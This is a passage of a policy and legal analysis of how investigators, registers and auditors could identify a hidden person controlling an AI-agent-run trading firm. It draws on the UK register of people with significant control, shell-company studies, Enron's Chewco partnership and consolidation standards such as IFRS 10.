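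Suppose that the trading firm needs 5,000 voltage regulators. In the instruction variant, R adds a line to the system prompt one Tuesday that tells the agent to buy them from supplier K for up to $9.20 each. The agent pays K $9.10 each, or $45,500 in total, and its minutes praise K's reliability. Another supplier had offered the same part at $8.40, which would have saved the firm $3,500. An investigator could check whether K's reliability was the real reason:

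1. Restore the agent as it was that morning, with the same model, memory, standing instructions and price quotes, and connect it to simulated suppliers so that it cannot place a real order.
2. Run the decision 100 times with R's line in place, since an AI model may answer differently each time.
3. Run it 100 times without the line.
4. Run it 100 times with a harmless line in its place, in case any change to the prompt alters the result.

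If the agent chose K in 96 of the first hundred runs, 7 of the second and 8 of the third, R's line caused the difference. The minutes would then be a justification for R's choice.

But good advice changes decisions too. To tell advice from orders, the investigator could keep R's line but make following it a bad idea, for example by raising both R's limit and K's price to $30, or by adding a report that K's parts catch fire. An agent that refused to buy the parts would resemble the directors on Norfolk Island, while one that bought them anyway would be closer to Borgas.

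The test would work only if the firm had kept full records and the same model were still available. If the firm rented its model from a provider that had since replaced it, the investigator would be testing a different decision-maker.

Even an exact copy could mislead, because R's earlier instructions have shaped its memory. The agent has bought from K on R's orders for six months, and its memory records a satisfactory relationship, so it might choose K again on Tuesday without being told to. Removing all of R's earlier messages would mean inventing six months of trading that never happened, and nobody knows what the other suppliers would have offered.

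An unchanged decision would not rule out control by R either, since R may have ordered what the agent would have chosen anyway. Hua Wang Bank's argument failed for a similar reason: a transaction can be good for a company even though its directors never considered it.

In the design variant, R sends no messages that the investigator could remove. The investigator could delete the preference for R's supplier from the agent's goals and watch its purchases move elsewhere. This would prove that the preference affects the agent's purchases, but not who wrote it. If R had trained the preference into the model, the goals might contain no line to delete.

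The reserve variant suits the experiment better. If the $50,000 approval rule were removed, an agent that had kept its orders at $49,000 might start placing orders for $80,000. The difference would measure the effect of R's unused veto. In *Malayan Shipping* (1946), one of the cases the Australian judges reviewed in *Bywater*, a company's directors could not pass a valid resolution without the approval of a man in Melbourne, which helped establish that the company was resident in Australia. But he also arranged the company's ship charters himself, and R has done nothing comparable.

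Every variant of the experiment measures the effect of an instruction or rule. Investigators would still need account records, payments or a witness to connect the instruction or rule to R.

### Paid to be the responsible human

Borgas pretended to make decisions that another man made. Someone could equally be paid to pretend to make an AI's decisions. Borgas's firm already advertised "the provision of directors and other corporate officers", and businesses like it could easily supply a responsible human wherever the law requires one.

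As with nominee directorships, an inspector can compare the number of decisions with the time available. If an agent prepares 400 orders a day and one person has to approve them all in eight hours, that person has 72 seconds for each order. The inspector could also compare approval times with the length of the documents, slip in an order that any attentive person would refuse, or ask the person to explain last week's largest purchase without the agent's help. A record with no refusals is weaker evidence that the person isn't reviewing the orders, because a good agent may rarely propose anything worth refusing.

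Such a person may have little reason to learn the job. If the company's constitution contains a clause like Weavering's, they may not be liable for carelessness, and they receive the same fee however little they read. To get real supervision, legislators would have to limit those clauses or impose personal liability, as Argentina's bill does on promoters.

R could exploit this second kind of pretence. An inspector who found that the nominee approves every order within seconds and cannot explain any of them would naturally conclude that the AI runs the firm and the nominee is there to satisfy the law. If the inspector stopped there, they would have exposed the nominee without finding R.

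## Registers of beneficial owners: the British register of people with significant control

Since 2016 most British companies have had to investigate which human beings ultimately own or control them and report those people to Companies House, the state's registrar of companies. The aim is to identify these beneficial owners before anything goes wrong. British law calls them people with significant control, or PSCs, and anyone can look them up online.

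### The five conditions

Under Schedule 1A to the *Companies Act 2006*, an individual is a PSC if at least one of these conditions is true:

1. They hold more than 25% of the company's shares.
2. They hold more than 25% of its voting rights.
3. They can appoint or remove directors who have a majority of the votes on the board.
4. They have the right to exercise "significant influence or control" over the company, or actually exercise it.
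5. They have such influence or control over a trust or partnership that itself meets one of the other conditions.

The schedule covers some simple ways of hiding control. Shares that a nominee holds for someone else count as the other person's. If a shareholder can vote only as another person directs, or only with that person's consent, the votes count as that other person's. Two shareholders who have agreed to use their votes together are each treated as holding the combined total. An informal understanding is enough for the last two rules, provided it has some stability.

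The first three conditions are mostly arithmetic, but the fourth requires judgement, so the Act obliges ministers to issue guidance on it. Under the current version, the *Statutory guidance on the meaning of “significant influence or control” over companies* (2026), someone who can direct a company's activities has control, and someone who can ensure that it generally does what they want has significant influence. Either meets the condition, whether or not the person profits from it. The table applies the guidance to some common situations.

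| Situation | Normally a PSC under the fourth condition? |
| --- | --- |
| Someone can change the business plan or dismiss the chief executive without consulting anyone | Yes, even if they never do |
| Someone can veto the business plan without consulting anyone | Yes, even if they never do |
| A minority shareholder can veto winding up the company, as a protection | No |
| An outsider regularly directs a significant part of the board | Yes |
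| A founder with few shares left gives voting advice that the majority shareholders almost always follow | Yes |
| A lawyer, accountant or management consultant gives professional advice | No |
| A supplier, customer or lender deals with the company under a commercial contract | No |

An exempt role no longer protects a person if it differs materially from the usual one, or is one of several ways in which that person can influence the company. The guidance gives the example of a director who also owns intellectual property that the business needs and uses it to influence decisions.

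### How to own half a company and stay off the register

Suppose an investor directly owns 24% of a British company's shares. A foreign holding company owns another 52%, and many small shareholders own the rest. The investor and an unconnected partner each own exactly half of the holding company.

The investor's economic share of the British company is 24% plus half of 52%, or 50%. But under Schedule 1A, shares held through another company count only if the person has a "majority stake" in that company, which usually means most of its votes. Half is not a majority, so the holding company's 520 shares don't count, and the investor's holding under the Schedule is 24%. If the investor bought one more share in the holding company, all 520 would count and the figure would rise to 76%.

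The partner would also stay off the register, so the company might have no PSC to report. This is true only if the two are independent. If they had agreed to vote together, or if the investor dominated the holding company in practice, the investor would be a PSC. The register would then depend on somebody admitting to the agreement.

### Prompts, passwords and off switches

An AI agent cannot be a PSC, because the Act covers only individuals. The guidance does not mention AI, but its examples apply fairly well to the people who control an agent. In a company run by software, the agent's standing goals are largely the business plan, so a person who can rewrite them without anyone else's approval has close to an absolute right to change the plan. The power to shut down or replace the agent resembles the power to dismiss a chief executive. Holding the master password to the company's bank account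 is like having a veto over its spending.

The main objection is that a password gives its holder the ability to do something, but not always the right. An engineer may be able to log in and change an agent's goals while being forbidden by contract to do so. But under the guidance, rights can come from the company's constitution, share terms, agreements "or otherwise". A password that the company knowingly lets someone use as they please would probably count, while a stolen one probably would not until the thief actually exercised control by using it.

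The firm that hosts the agent can also switch it off, for example if the customer stops paying. The firm would normally fall within the exception for suppliers, and it is not an individual anyway. A person who owned the firm and also chose the agent's suppliers would have a much weaker claim to the exception.

### Whether R belongs on the register

Suppose again that R's trading firm is British. If the nominee holds the LLC on R's behalf, R is a PSC through the firm's shares, no matter how R steers the agent. An investigator would need evidence of the nominee arrangement, like the deed that named Gould in *Bywater*. The case is harder if R has no stake in the LLC and only the fourth condition could apply.

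R meets that condition in the instruction variant. The statutory guidance covers anyone "significantly involved in the management and direction" of a company, not just shadow directors, so R's argument that the instructions went to software matters less here, though it might defeat a shadow-director claim. The exception for professional advice would not help R either.

This test differs most from the tests for directors in the reserve variant. An unused right to control a company can make someone a PSC, whereas in *Hall* an unused power to act as a director did not make anyone a de facto director. R's right to edit the system prompt is probably enough to make R a PSC.

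R's veto over payments above $50,000 is less certain to count. Under Schedule 1A, a right that someone can use only in certain circumstances counts only if those circumstances have arisen or the person controls them. No payment that large has come up for approval, so R could argue that the veto does not yet count. But R could edit the prompt to make the agent propose one, which puts the circumstances within R's control.

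In the design variant, R has no remaining rights over the agent and gives it no instructions, so R is probably not a PSC. The closest example in the guidance is a founder whose advice shareholders still follow, but that founder keeps giving advice. The consulting fees do not strengthen the case for treating R as a PSC. Finance Uncovered's *There is a serious loophole in the 'beneficial owner' register* explains that the British register primarily records control, not financial benefit. At most, the firm should have listed R for the period before R gave up access.

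R should therefore be on the register in two of the variants. But the firm has to report R, and the nominee who makes its filings may not know that R exists.

### Identity checks since November 2025

For years, Companies House had little power to check what companies told it. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) mentions an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before appointment, and new people with significant control (PSCs) within 14 days of joining the register. Existing directors and PSCs had to do so in stages over the following year. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), each verified person receives a personal code, which they link to every PSC role they hold.

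Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that about 90% of live companies had complied with identity verification after a year. Companies House had verified more than 12 million appointments, and the process had led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data. Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) puts compliance more exactly at 88.1% of companies on 11 November, with another 11.4% on the way to compliance or enforcement.

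PSCs were slower than directors to verify their identities. By the end of June, 55% of directors but only 42% of PSCs had submitted a verified identity, according to official figures reported in Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026). Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports, from a freedom of information request, that 183,000 PSCs were in default in May and that the registrar had sent 983,000 warning letters since November.

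Penalties have been small so far. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the agency's first convictions, in which a London court fined three directors between £80 and £307, plus costs. A professional nominee could treat such a fine as a business expense. However, some cases that Companies House referred have ended in disqualification, which would put a nominee out of work.

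Companies that serve as directors or appear on the register as controllers do not yet have to name a person whose identity has been verified. Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform* describes the timing of that change as unclear. According to ICAEW's *Companies House* (2026), checks on the people who submit documents will not start before November 2027, so the registrar may not know who is filing on a company's behalf.

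Closing these gaps would still leave a bigger problem, because a passport proves someone's identity but not that they control a company. Finance Uncovered investigated Lemixton Solutions, a British company linked to millions of dollars of Uzbek state contracts. Its only director, shareholder and registered PSC was a 71-year-old woman from Kent, who had been listed as its PSC since 2018. When reporters asked about the contracts, a corporate services agency run by her son replied that she was a nominee who had given a client power of attorney over the company, and that neither she nor the agency knew about the contracts.

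In another case, the registered controller of a firm in an international surrogacy business was a Georgian man who had worked as a driver for a fertility clinic. He told reporters in the street that he controlled the firm but could not answer questions about it just then. Less than a week later, the firm filed papers removing him as its PSC.

Neither case involved a stolen identity, and both people could presumably have passed the new checks, as could R's nominee. Verification would still help an investigator a little by supplying a real person to question. Stand-ins who have proved their identity also cannot later claim that someone used their name without permission.

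### Shopping for an untraceable company

A controller can also hide by buying a company from a firm that never asks who the customer is. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easy this was by posing as 21 fictitious consultants who wanted a shell company, a company with no real business. They emailed 7,466 enquiries to 3,773 firms that form and sell companies, in 182 countries, and asked each what identity documents it needed.

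The researchers chose at random which firms received which version of the email. In the control version, the customer came from a wealthy country with little corruption, such as Norway. Other versions suggested a risk of corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the international rules, or offered extra money for confidentiality. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference in the replies would be due to the wording rather than the kind of firm.

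Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, which the researchers defined as a certified copy of a government photo document, and about 22% asked for no identity document. Firms that read about the rules were no more likely to follow them. Firms demanded certified documents in reply to about 19% of enquiries, and an offer of extra money cut that share to 14%.

Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries. In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no identity documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of 1,722 American firms met the full standard, and firms in Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada were among the most willing to supply an untraceable company.

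Findley and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, before Britain introduced its identity checks, with just over 5,400 enquiries. The share of all enquiries, including unanswered ones, that led to an offer with no identity check rose from 8.7% to 10%. The two groups of firms were different, so the increase may mean little, but the results show no sign that a decade of new rules had made it harder to buy a company without an identity check.

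The experiment measured only whether firms asked for a document. A firm that followed every rule could still receive the nominee's passport and never learn of R, so firms may fail to find controllers more often than these figures indicate.

### What known concealment schemes have in common

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the international standards against money laundering. It and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, studied 106 cases in which people had hidden their ownership of companies or assets. Their report, *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), found nominees in a large majority of the cases. Many of the nominees were informal "straw men", such as a spouse, a child or a business associate.

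Most of the cases also involved professionals such as lawyers, accountants or company-formation firms. The study judged about half of these to have been complicit, so a scheme can work even if the professionals do not understand it. Only four intermediaries had reported anything suspicious, but banks' records were invaluable to investigators in many of the cases.

The study also found that the real owner usually kept some direct control alongside the stand-ins. Direct control tends to leave payments, messages or signatures that can help identify R. But the study could include only schemes that someone uncovered, and an owner who had given up all direct control would have been harder to catch. An AI agent makes it easier to give up direct control because it can carry out the owner's wishes without a trusted human helper, as in the design variant. Past cases may therefore overstate how often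 a modern controller leaves a trail.

### The rules outside Britain

FATF's Recommendation 24 requires countries to ensure that their authorities can quickly obtain accurate information about who owns and controls companies. When Findley, Nielson and Sharman wrote their 2012 report, they knew of only one company registry, Jersey's, that held the names of beneficial owners. Since its 2022 revision, the recommendation has required countries to have a public body that holds this information, or an equally efficient alternative. Countries must also prevent the misuse of nominees, for example by making them disclose whom they act for. FATF will assess Britain again in 2027, and Spotlight on Corruption expects the reliability of the British register to be a major issue.

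The European Union's Regulation 2024/1624, which will apply from July 2027, sets the threshold at 25% or more, so someone with exactly a quarter of the shares will count in the EU but not in Britain. It also multiplies percentages along a chain of companies and adds up the results. The investor with half of the holding company would have 24% plus 26%, or 50%, and would count. For control by other means, the test is whether someone can impose relevant decisions on a company, including through informal nominees. That would probably cover R's daily instructions and unused editing rights, but it is much harder to apply to goals that R can no longer change.

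The United States, by contrast, has narrowed its reporting requirement. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to make most small companies report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. The Act defines a beneficial owner as anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or exercises "substantial control" over it. In March 2025, FinCEN issued a rule exempting every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies that register to do business there must still report, but do not have to name American owners.

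Under the Act, a company formed in Delaware therefore does not have to tell the federal government who owns or controls it, even if all its owners live abroad. Delaware does not ask for those names either when someone forms an ordinary LLC. The proposed AIC would publicly name its single member, but that member would be another Delaware entity with the same exemption. The exemption is in an agency rule, not the Act, so a later administration could reverse it without Congress.

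The exemption also weakens registers elsewhere. If R's British trading firm belongs to a Delaware LLC, the firm must look through the LLC for a human controller, but Companies House would have no American filing to check its answer against. Even before the Act took effect, it was easy to hide who owned a Delaware company. According to Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists*, an American radio journalist set up one company in Belize and another in Delaware in 2012. The seller in Belize followed the identification rule, but the seller in Delaware sold the journalist a company called "Delawho?" without asking any questions.

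### Who should be able to look

Open registers expose honest owners as well as dishonest ones. A company owner challenged Luxembourg's register, arguing that publication put him and his family at risk of fraud, kidnapping and blackmail. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that giving the general public access seriously interfered with privacy and went further than fighting money laundering required. Several member states closed their registers to the public soon afterwards.

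The court accepted that journalists and campaign groups investigating financial crime have a legitimate interest in the information, and EU laws passed in 2024 give them a right of access on that basis. Supporters of open registers reply that outsiders often do not know what they are looking for until they search. The surrogacy firm's case supports this view. Reporters looked up its controller, found an implausible name and went to question him. The firm removed him from the register within a week. Britain keeps its register public but withholds PSCs' home addresses and exact dates of birth, and it can hide the details of people who face a serious risk of violence.

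The British compromise seems better for finding hidden controllers, as long as the protection for people at risk works. Someone who files a false entry risks little if only an official with no reason for suspicion can see it. But an open register helps less when an entry looks ordinary. Lemixton's entry looked ordinary, and its registered controller came under scrutiny only because reporters were asking about the Uzbek contracts. R's nominee may also look like any other small-business owner, and journalists and competitors can't see the agent's prompt history.

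### Linking a machine's identity to a human's

Proposals such as Hoel and Aguirre's registry and the A-corp certificate would extend this kind of identification to AI agents. Kurz (2026), in *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, proposes a more general system covering humans, companies and machines. Since a machine cannot bear legal consequences, it would have to be linked to a human or company that can.

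Kurz would also cap a company's level of assurance, meaning how far others can trust its identity, at that of the people accountable for it. Those people would need valid authority to act for the company. If the trading firm's nominee had proved their identity only with an email address, the firm could not use its own registration papers to qualify for a large loan.

Kurz objects that existing systems often demand the strongest proof from everyone at the start. This collects more personal data than most transactions need and shuts out people who cannot supply it. Under the proposal, the proof required would depend on the act. An agent might need only a contact address to ask for a price, but a verified human behind it to sign a $2 million contract. Each time someone relied on an identity, the system would record what they had checked and which law applied, so that an auditor could later reconstruct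 what happened.

This would help establish who had accepted responsibility for an agent on the day it made a disputed trade. It would not reveal R, because the nominee could supply a real passport and a valid authority from the LLC. To find R, the system would have to link a verified human to every account that can edit the agent's prompt, approve its payments or switch it off. In the instruction variant, R could still borrow the nominee's login, but would be using it most mornings, from a device and at times that might not match the nominee's. In the design variant, R would have no current account to link, so the system would need to keep the name of whoever wrote the original goals, even after that person had given up access.

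## Who controls an entity on autopilot: Enron and the accounting rules

An identity check requires a person to identify, but accountants have long had to deal with entities that nobody appears to direct. A special-purpose entity, or SPE, is a company, trust or partnership created for one narrow task, such as buying a building and leasing it out. Its founding documents may fix almost everything it does, leaving its managers little to decide. AASB's *Interpretation 112 Consolidation* (2009), the Australian Accounting Standards Board's version of an international rule called SIC-12, describes such entities as running on "autopilot".

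Auditors need to know who controls an SPE because a company that controls another entity must consolidate it, which means combining the entity's assets, debts and income with its own in one set of accounts. If a company owes $100 million and controls an SPE that owes outsiders $60 million, its consolidated accounts must show $160 million of debt. If it doesn't control the SPE, it can report only its own $100 million and will look safer to lenders. Companies therefore have a reason to control an SPE while appearing not to.

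### Enron and Chewco

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. A special committee of its board investigated the company's dealings with partnerships that Enron employees ran. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) found that the trouble began with a partnership called Chewco.

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, set up an investment partnership called JEDI. Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares, and CalPERS $250 million in cash. Because the two controlled JEDI jointly, Enron kept JEDI's debts off its balance sheet. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger fund, so it agreed to buy CalPERS out of JEDI for $383 million. Unless another partner took CalPERS's place, Enron would have to consolidate JEDI.

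Andrew Fastow, who ran Enron's finance group, proposed to manage the new partner, Chewco, himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders. So Michael Kopper, who reported to Fastow and was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply, took his place. Enron's code of conduct still required the chairman to approve Kopper's role, but Powers and colleagues found no evidence that the chairman had done so.

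Under the American rules of the time, Enron could leave an SPE out of its accounts only on two conditions. An independent owner had to invest at least 3% of the SPE's assets and keep that money at risk throughout, and that owner had to control the SPE. Enron and Kopper could not find an outside investor. Chewco first bought CalPERS's interest entirely with bank loans that Enron guaranteed, and in December 1997 it replaced them with three sources of money:

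1. Barclays Bank lent $240 million, which Enron guaranteed.
2. JEDI advanced $132 million.
3. Chewco's partners put in $11.5 million as equity, which was 3% of the $383.5 million total.

Kopper supplied only about $125,000 of the equity. The remaining $11.4 million came from Barclays, which lent it to two companies behind Chewco. The documents called these loans "certificates" and the interest "yield", so that Barclays could treat the money as a loan while Enron treated it as equity.

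Barclays also wanted security. On 30 December JEDI wired $6.6 million into accounts pledged to the bank, so at most $4.9 million of the $11.5 million was still at risk, or about 1.3% of Chewco's capital. Even if the rest of Barclays's money really was equity, Chewco had less than half the outside equity it needed.

In November 2001 Enron announced that it would consolidate Chewco and JEDI retroactively from 1997. The table gives the effect in millions of dollars.

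| Year | Net income originally reported | Reduction | Debt added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 561 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 628 |

The reductions in income totaled $405 million over the four years. A shortfall of $6.6 million had determined how Enron should report more than $700 million of debt in 1997 alone. Enron filed for bankruptcy less than a month after the announcement, although the committee did not investigate what caused the collapse.

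### What the 3% rule caught

The missing equity settled the accounting, so nobody had to decide the much harder question of who controlled Chewco. Kopper had complete authority over Chewco when he formed it, but in December 1997 a new partnership agreement slightly limited that authority. He also transferred his interest in Chewco's limited partner to William Dodson, whom Enron's finance staff later knew as his domestic partner. Powers and colleagues thought these changes might have been enough to show that Kopper was not in control. Even if he was, he may have been too junior for his control to count as Enron's.

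A fixed percentage therefore exposed an arrangement that a test of control might have missed. But people can design a deal to meet a fixed percentage. If Enron had found an outsider willing to risk the missing $6.6 million, its case for keeping the debt off its balance sheet would have been far stronger, even though Chewco would have served the same purpose.

The payments to Kopper were suspicious whatever the percentage. He received about $2 million in management fees, and nobody the committee interviewed could explain how Enron had set them or what work they were for. Chewco needed little management, and for most of the period an Enron employee did the work on Enron's time. By the time Enron bought Chewco out in 2001, Kopper and Dodson had also received about $10.5 million on their $125,000 investment. R's consulting fees raise the same question of what R did to earn them.

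Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, reviewed the deal in 1997. Andersen's chief executive testified that the firm knew a large financial institution had supplied the $11.4 million but did not know about the pledged cash. Andersen's working papers show that it traced a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco, the source of that cash. The committee could not determine whether this work should have revealed the pledge.

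The committee had no power to compel evidence, and Kopper and Andersen declined to discuss why Chewco broke the rules. One of its three members had also sat on Enron's board at the time, although he took no part in judging the board's conduct. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), a senior Andersen partner called the report "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted blame to others. This criticism is a fair reason for caution about whom the report blames, but the equity calculation does not depend on the committee's impartiality. Andersen itself agreed that Chewco lacked enough equity at risk after seeing the loan documents in 2001.

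### Who set the autopilot

American rule-makers had tried to tighten the treatment of SPEs between 1989 and 1996, but Deloitte notes that companies frequently went on structuring deals to stay off the balance sheet. SIC-12 set no minimum percentage. An auditor applying it looked at the substance of the relationship, using four main signs that a company controlled an SPE:

- The SPE worked on the company's behalf and met its particular business needs.
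- The company could make the decisions needed to obtain most of the SPE's benefits, or had delegated them by setting up an autopilot.
- The company had rights to most of the benefits.
- The company kept most of the risks of ownership.

An SPE did not have to show all four. Enron would probably have had to consolidate Chewco under SIC-12 even without the pledged cash. Chewco existed to keep JEDI off Enron's balance sheet, and Enron had guaranteed the $240 million loan. Barclays was a lender, not an owner, because the payments it was to receive were interest, whatever the documents called them.

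The reasoning behind SIC-12 also fits design control better than any of the tests for directors do. According to AASB, an autopilot is often evidence that whoever set it up exercised control at the start for their own benefit, and that this control "is being perpetuated". In the design variant, R wrote a preference for R's own supplier into the agent's goals and then gave up all access. On this reasoning, R's silence since then would not matter, because each purchase from that supplier carries out R's original decision.

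However, SIC-12 dealt with entities whose contracts settled almost everything in advance. An SPE that collects rent and passes it to a lender makes few choices, while R's agent compares quotes, negotiates prices and reacts to shortages. R's goals may determine purchases from the favoured supplier, but they do not settle the rest of the business in the same way. The argument that R controls the firm is therefore strongest if those purchases make up most of its trade.

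### Power, returns and the link between them

The International Accounting Standards Board issued a new standard, IFRS 10, in May 2011, according to the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements*. It replaced SIC-12's separate treatment of SPEs with one test for every kind of entity. Australia uses the same test, and AASB (2026) gives the current wording. A company controls an entity only if all three of these conditions are true:

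1. It has power, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that significantly affect the entity's returns.
2. It receives, or is exposed to, returns that vary with the entity's performance.
3. It can use its power to affect the amount of its own returns.

A right can give power even if its holder has never used it, but it must be "substantive", meaning the holder could use it in practice when a decision is needed. A right to dismiss a manager may not be substantive if no one else could do the job, or if the holder cannot get the information needed to decide.

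Protective rights do not give power either. They guard the holder's interests in exceptional circumstances or against fundamental changes to the business. A lender's right to seize assets after a missed payment is protective because it does not let the lender run the borrower's business.

A right that depends on some future event can still give power. One example in IFRS 10 is an entity that owns debts and passes the repayments to investors. The only decisions that affect its returns come when a debtor defaults, so whoever can manage the defaults has power, even if no debtor has defaulted yet. Likewise, a person who steps in only when an AI agent meets an unusual problem may control the firm, if those problems determine its profit.

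IFRS 10 gives less weight than SIC-12 to having set the autopilot. An auditor must still consider an entity's purpose and design, but designing the entity is not enough for control and suggests only that the designer had an opportunity to obtain rights, which the auditor should then look for. This is more precise than SIC-12, but it makes it easier for someone to set up a system for their own benefit, give up power over it, and avoid being treated as its controller.

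### R's share of the profit

IFRS 10 applies to entities that prepare accounts, and R is a person, so suppose R acts through a consulting company that R owns. The company holds R's rights over the agent and receives the monthly fees, which total 60% of the trading firm's annual profit before fees. The nominee receives a flat $12,000 a year, and the LLC that owns the firm keeps the rest.

| | Poor year | Good year | Difference |
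| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit before fees | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| R's consultancy | $120,000 | $600,000 | $480,000 |
| Nominee | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| LLC | $68,000 | $388,000 | $320,000 |

The consultancy takes 60% of any change in profit. The nominee's flat fee also technically counts as a variable return, because the firm might be unable to pay it, but it varies far less than the consultancy's share.

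If R can rewrite the agent's goals, the consultancy has power because it can direct what the firm buys and sells. It can use that power to increase its fees, since every extra $100,000 of profit brings it $60,000. All three conditions appear to be met in the instruction variant, where R edits the prompt most mornings. They also appear to be met in the reserve variant, because an unused right to edit counts under IFRS 10, as it does for the British register.

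R's best defence would be that the consultancy is only an agent of the LLC, meaning that it acts on the LLC's behalf. IFRS 10 treats a decision-maker as an agent who does not control the entity if a single party can dismiss them at any time without giving a reason. The LLC owns the firm, so it presumably has the legal right to end the consultancy's contract. But a nominee who has never heard of R and has no password to revoke R's access may be unable to do so in practice.

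The size of the fee also counts against R. A decision-maker can be an agent only if its pay matches its services and follows the usual terms for such work. In one IFRS 10 example, a fund manager is still an agent despite earning 1% of the fund's assets, plus 20% of all its profits if they reach a set level, and owning 2% of the fund. R would need to explain why occasional work on a prompt was worth $600,000 a year.

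### If R has only the off switch

Suppose R's consultancy still receives 60% of the profit but can no longer edit the goals or approve payments. It can only shut down the agent. If the contract allows this only in an emergency, such as when the agent starts placing illegal orders, the right is protective. The consultancy then has large variable returns but no power, so it doesn't control the firm.

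If R may press the switch at any time, control is harder to judge. R could stop the firm's trading but could not choose its suppliers or prices. An auditor must also consider whether the holder of a right would benefit from using it, and shutting the firm down in a good year would cost the consultancy $600,000 in annual fees. The consultancy would probably not control the firm under IFRS 10, although the threat of a shutdown might influence whoever writes the goals. SIC-12 was stricter on this point, since it listed the power to dissolve an SPE unilaterally as a sign of control.

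The answer changes again if R can also choose the replacement agent. R could then switch off an agent and install one that buys from the supplier R prefers. That resembles a right to appoint and remove the people who run a company, which is a recognised source of power. An auditor therefore needs to know who decides what happens after the agent stops.

In the design variant, R has no rights left, so the consultancy has no power under IFRS 10 even though it still collects 60% of the profit. The LLC may be in control if it can actually change the goals. If nobody can, there may be no controller to consolidate the firm, because the agent is not an entity. But such a large share of the profit gives R a strong incentive to keep some influence, so an auditor should check carefully for an overlooked password or an unwritten understanding before accepting that R has given up control.

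R's interest in the supplier could also make the fees misleading. Suppose R owns the supplier outright and the trading firm overpays it by $100,000. The consultancy's fee falls by $60,000, but the supplier gains $100,000, so R is $40,000 better off before tax. An auditor who looked only at the fee would think R wanted the firm to keep its costs down.

### The American test

After Enron's collapse, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets American accounting rules, wrote a new test for "variable interest entities". Roughly, these are entities whose owners have too little money at risk or lack the usual power to direct them. Mondaq's *Off Balance Sheet Arrangements Report and Recommendations of the SEC* reports that the SEC, the American securities regulator, found new structures designed to work around the test. FASB amended the test in June 2009 and added the changes to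 its rulebook through *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009).

BDO's *Control and Consolidation (Applying ASC 810)* divides the current test into power and economics. Power is the ability to direct the activities that most significantly affect the entity's economic performance. Economics is an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity. A company with both normally has to consolidate the entity.

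An American auditor applies this test before considering who has the votes, and EY (2024) notes that power may come from "equity interests or other means". For R's firm, the auditor would start with the editing rights and the 60% fee, and the LLC's formal ownership would matter less. When R can rewrite the goals, the result would probably be the same as under IFRS 10. The results would probably also match in the design variant, because R receives significant benefits but can no longer direct anything.

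### Looking for a controller nobody has mentioned

These tests apply only once an auditor knows that R exists. Finding R falls mainly under the rules on related parties, which are people or entities with close ties to a company, including those who control or significantly influence it. The international standard IAS 24, as published by Better Regulation (2017), covers how a company identifies and discloses its dealings with them. For British audits, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 550 Related Parties* (2025) sets out what the auditor must do. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, adapted it from the international standard ISA 550.

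The auditor must ask managers who the company's related parties are and what business it did with them. The auditor must also inspect bank and legal confirmations, minutes and other relevant records for undisclosed relationships. If a significant transaction falls outside the normal course of business, the auditor must ask what it was for and whether a related party could be involved.

When an auditor finds an undisclosed related party, the auditor must ask the managers to identify every transaction with that party and explain why the company's controls missed it. The auditor must then test those transactions and reconsider whether there are others. If the managers seem to have hidden the party on purpose, the auditor must consider what this means for the rest of the audit. A related party with "dominant influence" may also be a sign of fraud.

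R's firm would be difficult to audit under these rules. A nominee who has never heard of R can honestly say that they know of no other related party, and can sign the required written statement, which covers only the relationships they are aware of. The firm's purchases from R's supplier are part of its ordinary business, so they might not trigger the extra questions about unusual transactions. The FRC acknowledges that managers may be unaware of some related parties and that related-party relationships offer more opportunity for collusion and concealment.

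R's dominance would also be hard to see. In a conventional firm, an auditor might notice a founder who overrules everyone else. Here the auditor would meet a passive nominee and an agent that seems to make the decisions. The nominee's passivity should lead the auditor to ask who chose the agent's goals and who could change them.

### Evidence for an AI-run firm

The cash transfer from JEDI to Barclays mattered more in the Chewco case than anyone's description of the deal. An auditor of an AI-run firm could likewise begin with records that do not depend on what the nominee or the agent says:

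- Payment flows show who benefits. The auditor can list everyone whose income from the firm rises with its profit, ask what work each of them did, and check who owns the main suppliers.
- Hosting and model bills show who keeps the agent running. If an AI-run firm has no such costs in its accounts, someone else is probably paying them. Chewco's accounts would have had a similar gap, since an Enron employee did its office work.
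- Administrator accounts show who can edit the goals, approve payments or shut down the agent. The auditor should get the list from the hosting company directly, including the phone number or email address that can reset each password.
- The history of changes to the agent's instructions shows when each line appeared and which account added it. The auditor can compare those dates with changes in suppliers or prices, if the logs are reliable.
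- Documents from the firm's launch may show who ordered and paid for the original goals. In the Chewco case, a letter agreement dated 30 December 1997 provided for the pledged cash.

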